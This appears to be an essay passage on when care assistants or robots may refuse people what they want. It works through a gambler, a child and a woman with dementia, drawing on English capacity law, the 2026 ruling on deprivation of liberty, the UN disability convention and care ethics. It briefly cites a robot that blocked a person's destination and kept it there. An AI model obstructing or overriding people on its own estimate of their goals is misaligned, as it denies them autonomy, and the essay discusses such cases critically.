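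A machine can go wrong by refusing or by giving in, and Christian finds both fears in science fiction. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the computer HAL refuses to let an astronaut back into the ship. In "The Veldt", an automated nursery surrounds children with scenes of whatever they think about, which makes their increasingly dark thoughts even darker.

Refusing to help someone do something doesn't always prevent them from doing it. An assistant that won't move the rent money leaves the gambler free to move it himself. But if the woman's front door opens only when a robot unlocks it, the robot can keep her inside simply by not unlocking it.

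### Four grounds for saying no

Christian offers four possible justifications for denying people what they apparently want, without choosing between them. Caregivers may have values of their own, so a parent's wish to keep a child alive overrides the child's wish to explore an electrical socket. They may be acting for the person's future self, who will be grateful. They may be serving the person's higher purposes when these conflict with a passing desire. Or they may care about what is objectively good for the person, whatever the person wants.

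| Ground for refusing | What the caregiver must know | Could a goal-agnostic assistant know it? |
|---|---|---|
| The caregiver's own values | What is likely to happen, and which outcomes the caregiver won't accept | Yes |
| The person's future self | What this person will later be glad of | Only where almost anyone would be glad |
| The person's higher purposes | What this person's purposes are, and which matter most to them | No |
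| The person's objective good | What is good for people in general, and this person's health and circumstances | Yes, if someone supplies an account of what is good |

The child is the easy case. A parent could cite any of the four grounds, although a two-year-old has hardly any higher purposes except those that staying alive would serve. A goal-agnostic assistant would handle this case as well as a parent, because electrocution would end the child's control over everything. The assistant needs to know that sockets are dangerous to small children, but not what this child wants.

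The gambler's case shows that the grounds for refusal are separate. Designers could give an assistant a value of its own by forbidding it to place bets. Christian sees a communal version of this ground in today's language models, which learn from the preferences of human raters and typically decline to help someone build a bomb. But a ban on betting would also keep the assistant from helping a man who puts five pounds on a horse once a year. Having values of one's own also explains a refusal without justifying it, since a carer who hated the accordion could hide one on the same basis.

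The gambler may well wish later that someone had stopped him. Christian mentions the Time Well Spent movement of 2016, which urged social media companies to serve what users would endorse afterwards instead of what they wanted on impulse. To do this for the gambler, an assistant would have to know how he feels the next morning. To appeal to his higher purposes, it would have to know even more. He may want above all to keep the flat where his children visit him, but the assistant couldn't learn that from his betting record.

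The gambler's objective good may also be hard to establish. Christian cites the neuroscientist Kent Berridge, who has shown that wanting and liking depend on separate reward systems in the brain. The gambler may want the next bet intensely and hardly enjoy it. This finding makes his behavior weaker evidence of what is good for him, but a caregiver can't tell from it how much he enjoys an evening at the races with his brother.

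An assistant that increases his control has a different reason to refuse, because losing money leaves him able to do less. Say he has £1,000, and each doubling of his money gives him one more bit of control. If he stakes £800 on a fair coin toss, he ends up with either £1,800 or £200 and loses 0.74 bits on average, so the assistant should refuse to place the bet. But if he gives the £800 to his daughter, he loses 2.32 bits. An assistant that counts only his control should therefore object about three times as strongly to the gift.

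The woman at the door is the hardest of the three cases. A carer acting on their own values might lock the door for her safety, but also for an unbroken night's sleep. There may be no future self who would thank the carer, since she may not remember the night and her dementia will probably get worse. Her higher purpose seems to be looking after her children, but going to the school won't serve it. Her objective good is a reason to keep her out of the cold, but it may also be a reason to take her for a walk if she has been indoors for a week.

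### The right to be unwise

Compare her with a woman of the same age who has no dementia and likes walking at night. Suppose the walk gives either of them 1 bit of control for one night, but carries a 1 percent risk of an accident that would end all their control, when they could otherwise expect 2 bits a day for 1,000 days. The average loss is 0.01 × 2 × 1,000, or 20 bits, which is more than the 1 bit gained, so an assistant that maximises control should lock both of them in.

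On Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, an open door would add less to the confused woman's power, because she would seldom get where she meant to go. But the other woman's gain is still only 1 bit, against a loss of 20 bits.

English law treats the two women differently. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, carers must assume that someone can make her own decision unless there is enough evidence that she can't. They can't conclude this merely because her decision is unwise, and they must first take all practicable steps to help her decide. She lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to do at least one of four things:

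- understand the relevant information
- retain it
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision.

The test applies to a particular decision at a particular time. The woman with dementia may be able to choose her supper but not decide about the walk, or decide about a walk at noon but not at two in the morning.

The other woman passes the test, so the Act gives nobody the power to keep her in. The gambler's case depends on an assessment. Foolish bets alone don't show that he lacks capacity, but an assessor might find that a disorder prevents him from weighing what he knows about the rent. The Act has little to do with the child, because its powers over people who lack capacity mostly exclude those under 16.

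A goal-agnostic assistant could apply much of this test, since the test concerns how someone decides and not what she wants. The assistant could tell the woman that it is below freezing outside, ask her a minute later what the weather is like, and learn something about her memory without estimating her goal. It is harder to establish whether she can weigh the information. A woman who says the cold doesn't matter may have failed to weigh it, or she may have weighed it against a walk that means a great deal to her.

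If she does lack capacity, carers must act in her best interests. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explain that it leaves this term undefined because it has to cover so many different decisions. Instead, the Act requires carers to consider all the relevant circumstances, including:

- her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything she wrote down while she had capacity
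- the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her decision
- the views of the people who look after her, if it is practical and appropriate to ask them
- whether she is likely to regain capacity, and when.

They must also encourage her to take part in the decision and consider whether something less restrictive would work as well.

Locking her in counts as restraint even if she doesn't resist. The carer must reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to her, and it must be proportionate to how likely and how serious that harm is. An assistant could estimate both. But someone would still have to consider whether a walk around the garden in a warm coat would satisfy her, and that depends on what she was hoping to do.

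### When she tries the handle

A locked door can also amount to a deprivation of liberty, which needs separate legal authorisation. In *Cheshire West* (2014), the UK Supreme Court made this depend only on whether the person was under continuous supervision and control and whether they were free to leave. A robot could have checked both without learning anything about what the person wanted.

The court overruled that decision in June 2026. *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* (Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene, 2026) explains that courts must now consider the whole situation, including the type, duration and effects of the restrictions and whether the person objects. The judges called it a "fairly limited" restriction to lock a care home's doors to stop vulnerable residents from wandering into the street.

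The court also held that someone who lacks the capacity to decide where to live can still consent to living somewhere, for the purpose of deciding whether she is deprived of her liberty. She must be aware of her surroundings, have a basic understanding of her situation, and show that she accepts it. If she can express a view, that view usually settles the question. The legal status of a shut door can therefore depend on whether she is content to leave it shut or tries it every night.

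Effective empowerment only partly reflects this difference. Locking a door that she never tries doesn't lower her score, which roughly fits the ruling. But locking one that she tries every night doesn't lower it either, so the most persistent objection has no effect on the score. In the same way, a box in front of the kitchen door didn't lower the score of a woman who always headed there.

Government guidance on the ruling, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), tells staff to treat trying to leave, pushing carers away, or refusing care as a possible objection. It warns them not to mistake compliance for consent, and suggests asking "how do we know what this individual actually understands and wants?" Sedatives, fear, or a wish not to be a burden may hide the answer. Finding it may take several visits, a careful reading of the notes, and conversations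 with family and staff.

People find this difficult too. Weightmans' *Picking Up The Pieces* (2026), a law firm's review of the early cases, describes a young woman with a learning disability who lived in supported housing with locked outer doors. Her grandmother said the woman wanted to come home, but the woman had told different people different things. The judge drew no conclusion about her consent and held that the placement deprived her of her liberty.

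Solicitors Journal's *Re AR* reports another case, in which a judge accepted that a 25-year-old man could express preferences but not that he understood his living arrangements well enough to consent to them. The judge still found no deprivation of liberty, because the restrictions protected him and his life was fairly normal for someone with his needs. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Post-AGNI case tracker* (2026), most of the decisions so far depend on their own facts, so neither case helps much in predicting whether another locked door would count as a deprivation of liberty.

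Paying more attention to what people seem to want can also leave them with less protection. Under the 2014 test, people found to be deprived of their liberty got regular reviews and an independent person to look after their interests. Three charities that took part in the case called the new ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation" (Local Government Lawyer, *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*). If a robot wrongly recorded a resident as content, she could lose the review that would have revealed the mistake.

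### Will and preferences

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities protects the *legal capacity* of everyone with a disability, which is their ability to hold rights and to act on them. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities interprets this to mean that states must stop letting others decide for disabled adults based on those adults' best interests, and must support them in deciding for themselves. If nobody can determine what someone wants even after significant efforts, the people around her should act on the best interpretation of her will and preferences.

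The committee rejects tests like the one in the English Act. It argues that authorities apply them in ways that discriminate against people with disabilities, and that the tests rely on a presumed ability to assess the inner workings of another person's mind. It also insists that protection from undue influence must leave people the right to take risks and make mistakes. In its 2025 comments on North Korea, which the International Disability Alliance (2025) reproduces, the committee again called for an end to guardianship and every other form of substituted decision-making.

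The English Act treats the wishes of the woman at the door as one consideration among several, whereas the committee would have her carers start from them, perhaps by walking with her to the end of the road. Even then, her will may not be clear, because she wants to reach a school where nobody is waiting and presumably also wants not to freeze. But both standards require someone to ask what she wants, so neither supports an assistant that decides whether to let her out based only on her strength, her memory and the temperature.

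Designers of care robots could also adopt a requirement from Article 12, whatever they think about goals. According to the treaty text published by the International Disability Alliance, measures affecting how people exercise their legal capacity must be free of conflicts of interest, last for the shortest time possible and undergo regular, independent review. A company that charges monthly for a robot benefits when customers keep needing it, so someone else should review whether the door stays locked.

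### Earlier wishes or present contentment?

A person's wishes before dementia may conflict with how she feels now. The best-known dispute about this concerns Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. A medical student who visited her regularly described her as one of the happiest people he had known. She enjoyed her sandwiches, painted much the same picture every day and seemed to read her mystery novels at random. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that Margo had signed a document years earlier, asking not to be treated for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. The dispute is over whether her doctors should give her antibiotics if she then caught pneumonia.

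Dworkin thought they should respect the document. He distinguished *experiential interests*, such as the pleasure of eating a sandwich, from *critical interests*, which concern whether one's life as a whole goes well by one's own standards. Someone who has spent her life valuing independence and clear thought may have a critical interest in not ending it with dementia, even if she would be content. Dworkin defined autonomy as the ability to shape one's life according to one's character and convictions. Margo no longer had that ability, so he gave authority to the decision she made while she still had it.

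The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in a 1995 article, *Dworkin on Dementia*, that the doctors should treat the woman in front of them. People who sign such documents know little about what dementia will be like for them, and by the time they find out, they can no longer reconsider. Many people also take life more as it comes, rather than living by an overall conception of it as Dworkin supposed they do. More fundamentally, Dresser thought that if dementia changes someone's memory and character enough, it becomes less obvious why the earlier person should be able to bind the later one.

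A caregiver who follows Dworkin needs to know something like the person's biography, while one who follows Dresser needs to watch closely for pleasure and distress. An assistant that maximised Margo's control would give her the antibiotics because she would have no control if she died. It would reach Dresser's conclusion without considering whether Margo was happy.

Dresser's position seems stronger when following the earlier wish would mean withholding a simple treatment from a contented person. It is less clearly right about keeping a door locked. Suppose a keen walker writes at seventy that she would rather risk dying of cold than live behind a locked door. At eighty-four, she lives behind one and seems content. Keeping it locked respects how she feels now, but she may be content partly because she has stopped expecting to go out.

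The law doesn't settle the dispute either. The English checklist includes past and present wishes without ranking them. The 2026 ruling is closer to Dresser, because present acceptance can amount to consent, although under the government's guidance, assessors should also consider what the person said or did before. The UN committee supports advance planning and wants people to decide when their own instructions take effect. The walker could have written, for example, "My daughter may lock the door after the police have brought me home twice." A goal-agnostic assistant could not have worked out that rule from her situation.

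### The objection from care ethics

Care ethics, a tradition in moral philosophy that starts from relationships instead of general principles, raises a more basic objection. In *Caring* (1984), Nel Noddings wrote that caring begins with *engrossment*, open attention to the other person, followed by *motivational displacement*, in which the carer's energy shifts towards that person's ends. Joan Tronto, in *Moral Boundaries* (1993), began with attentiveness, or noticing that someone has a need. Responsibility and competence come next, and then responsiveness, which includes looking at how the person receives the care.

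On this view, designers make a mistake when they decide what an assistant will promote before it meets anyone. A robot that locks the door on the woman in her coat may be right about the cold, but she is frightened that her children are waiting in the dark. A good night carer would notice her fear, sit down with her and ask about her children. She needs comfort more than she needs the door open or shut, and counting the places she can reach does not measure comfort.

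The objection also applies to goal inference. A robot that correctly inferred she wanted to reach the school could take her there or refuse, and either would leave her frightened.

*Care Norms and Carebots* (Respess, 2026) applies this tradition to robots. Drawing on the care ethicist Maurice Hamington, Respess holds that the norms of good care emerge within particular relationships, through humble inquiry, connection and responsive action. A robot would have to learn from the relationship and improvise as it changed, which Respess thinks current robots can do only to a limited extent. Respess also argues that empathy involves recognizing and feeling a shared vulnerability, and that predicting which emotion to display cannot replace this.

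If the point about empathy is right, it counts against every care robot, however it chooses its actions. The point about inquiry is more damaging to goal-agnostic designs, because they deliberately avoid inferring the person's goals, which are what a good carer most wants to find out.

Defenders of assistants that do not infer goals can reply that knowing a person is different from optimising an estimate of her goals. A robot could know that she wakes at two, that her left hip hurts on stairs and that she calms down when someone sits beside her. It could also stop when she pushed it away. None of this requires a reward function for her, and doing without one might avoid a danger. An assistant that settles on an estimate of what someone wants and pursues it can stop responding to what that person does, like Du and colleagues' robot, which put a block on the person's destination and left it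 there.

This reply works well for abilities, routines and signs of distress, but less well for the reasons behind them. It is a fact about the woman's situation that she calms down when someone sits beside her. Her worry about her children explains when sitting beside her will help, but that worry is a fact about what she cares about. A robot could use it to choose its words without trying to help her reach the school, but an estimate of what matters to her would then be guiding its help.

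### What older people ask of assistants

*Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (Jiaxin An, 2025) brings together research on what older people want from AI agents. Many preferred agents that act only when asked, so they could decide whether to use each function. Some liked exercise reminders but insisted on being able to turn them off. They also wanted to be able to switch off the whole system and to control what it told their doctors. One participant wanted agents to tell people that "I'm a happy person".

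Low-income older adults in one study didn't want to make every decision unaided. They would accept an agent's advice on medication or on whether to see a doctor, which was expensive for them, as long as the agent stated that the advice came from verified sources. A hidden person played the part of the machine (a "Wizard of Oz" design), so the study shows what people would accept from a system that worked well.

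These findings come from a short position paper that doesn't give the sample sizes of the studies it cites, so they are better evidence of the kinds of wishes people have than of how common each one is. An also found no studies of how older people want to manage agents responsibly around others, for instance in a nursing home. Berridge's interviews about monitoring support the same conclusion about control. But people who can discuss privacy settings with a researcher can't tell us much about what the woman at the door would want.

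Giving people an off switch also limits what an assistant can refuse. If the gambler can switch it off at midnight, it can hold back the rent money only until he does. While he is calm, he could ask for an exception to the off switch, such as a one-day delay on any transfer to a betting account. The assistant could then refuse him at midnight without guessing at his higher purposes, because he would already have told it which of his wishes to resist.
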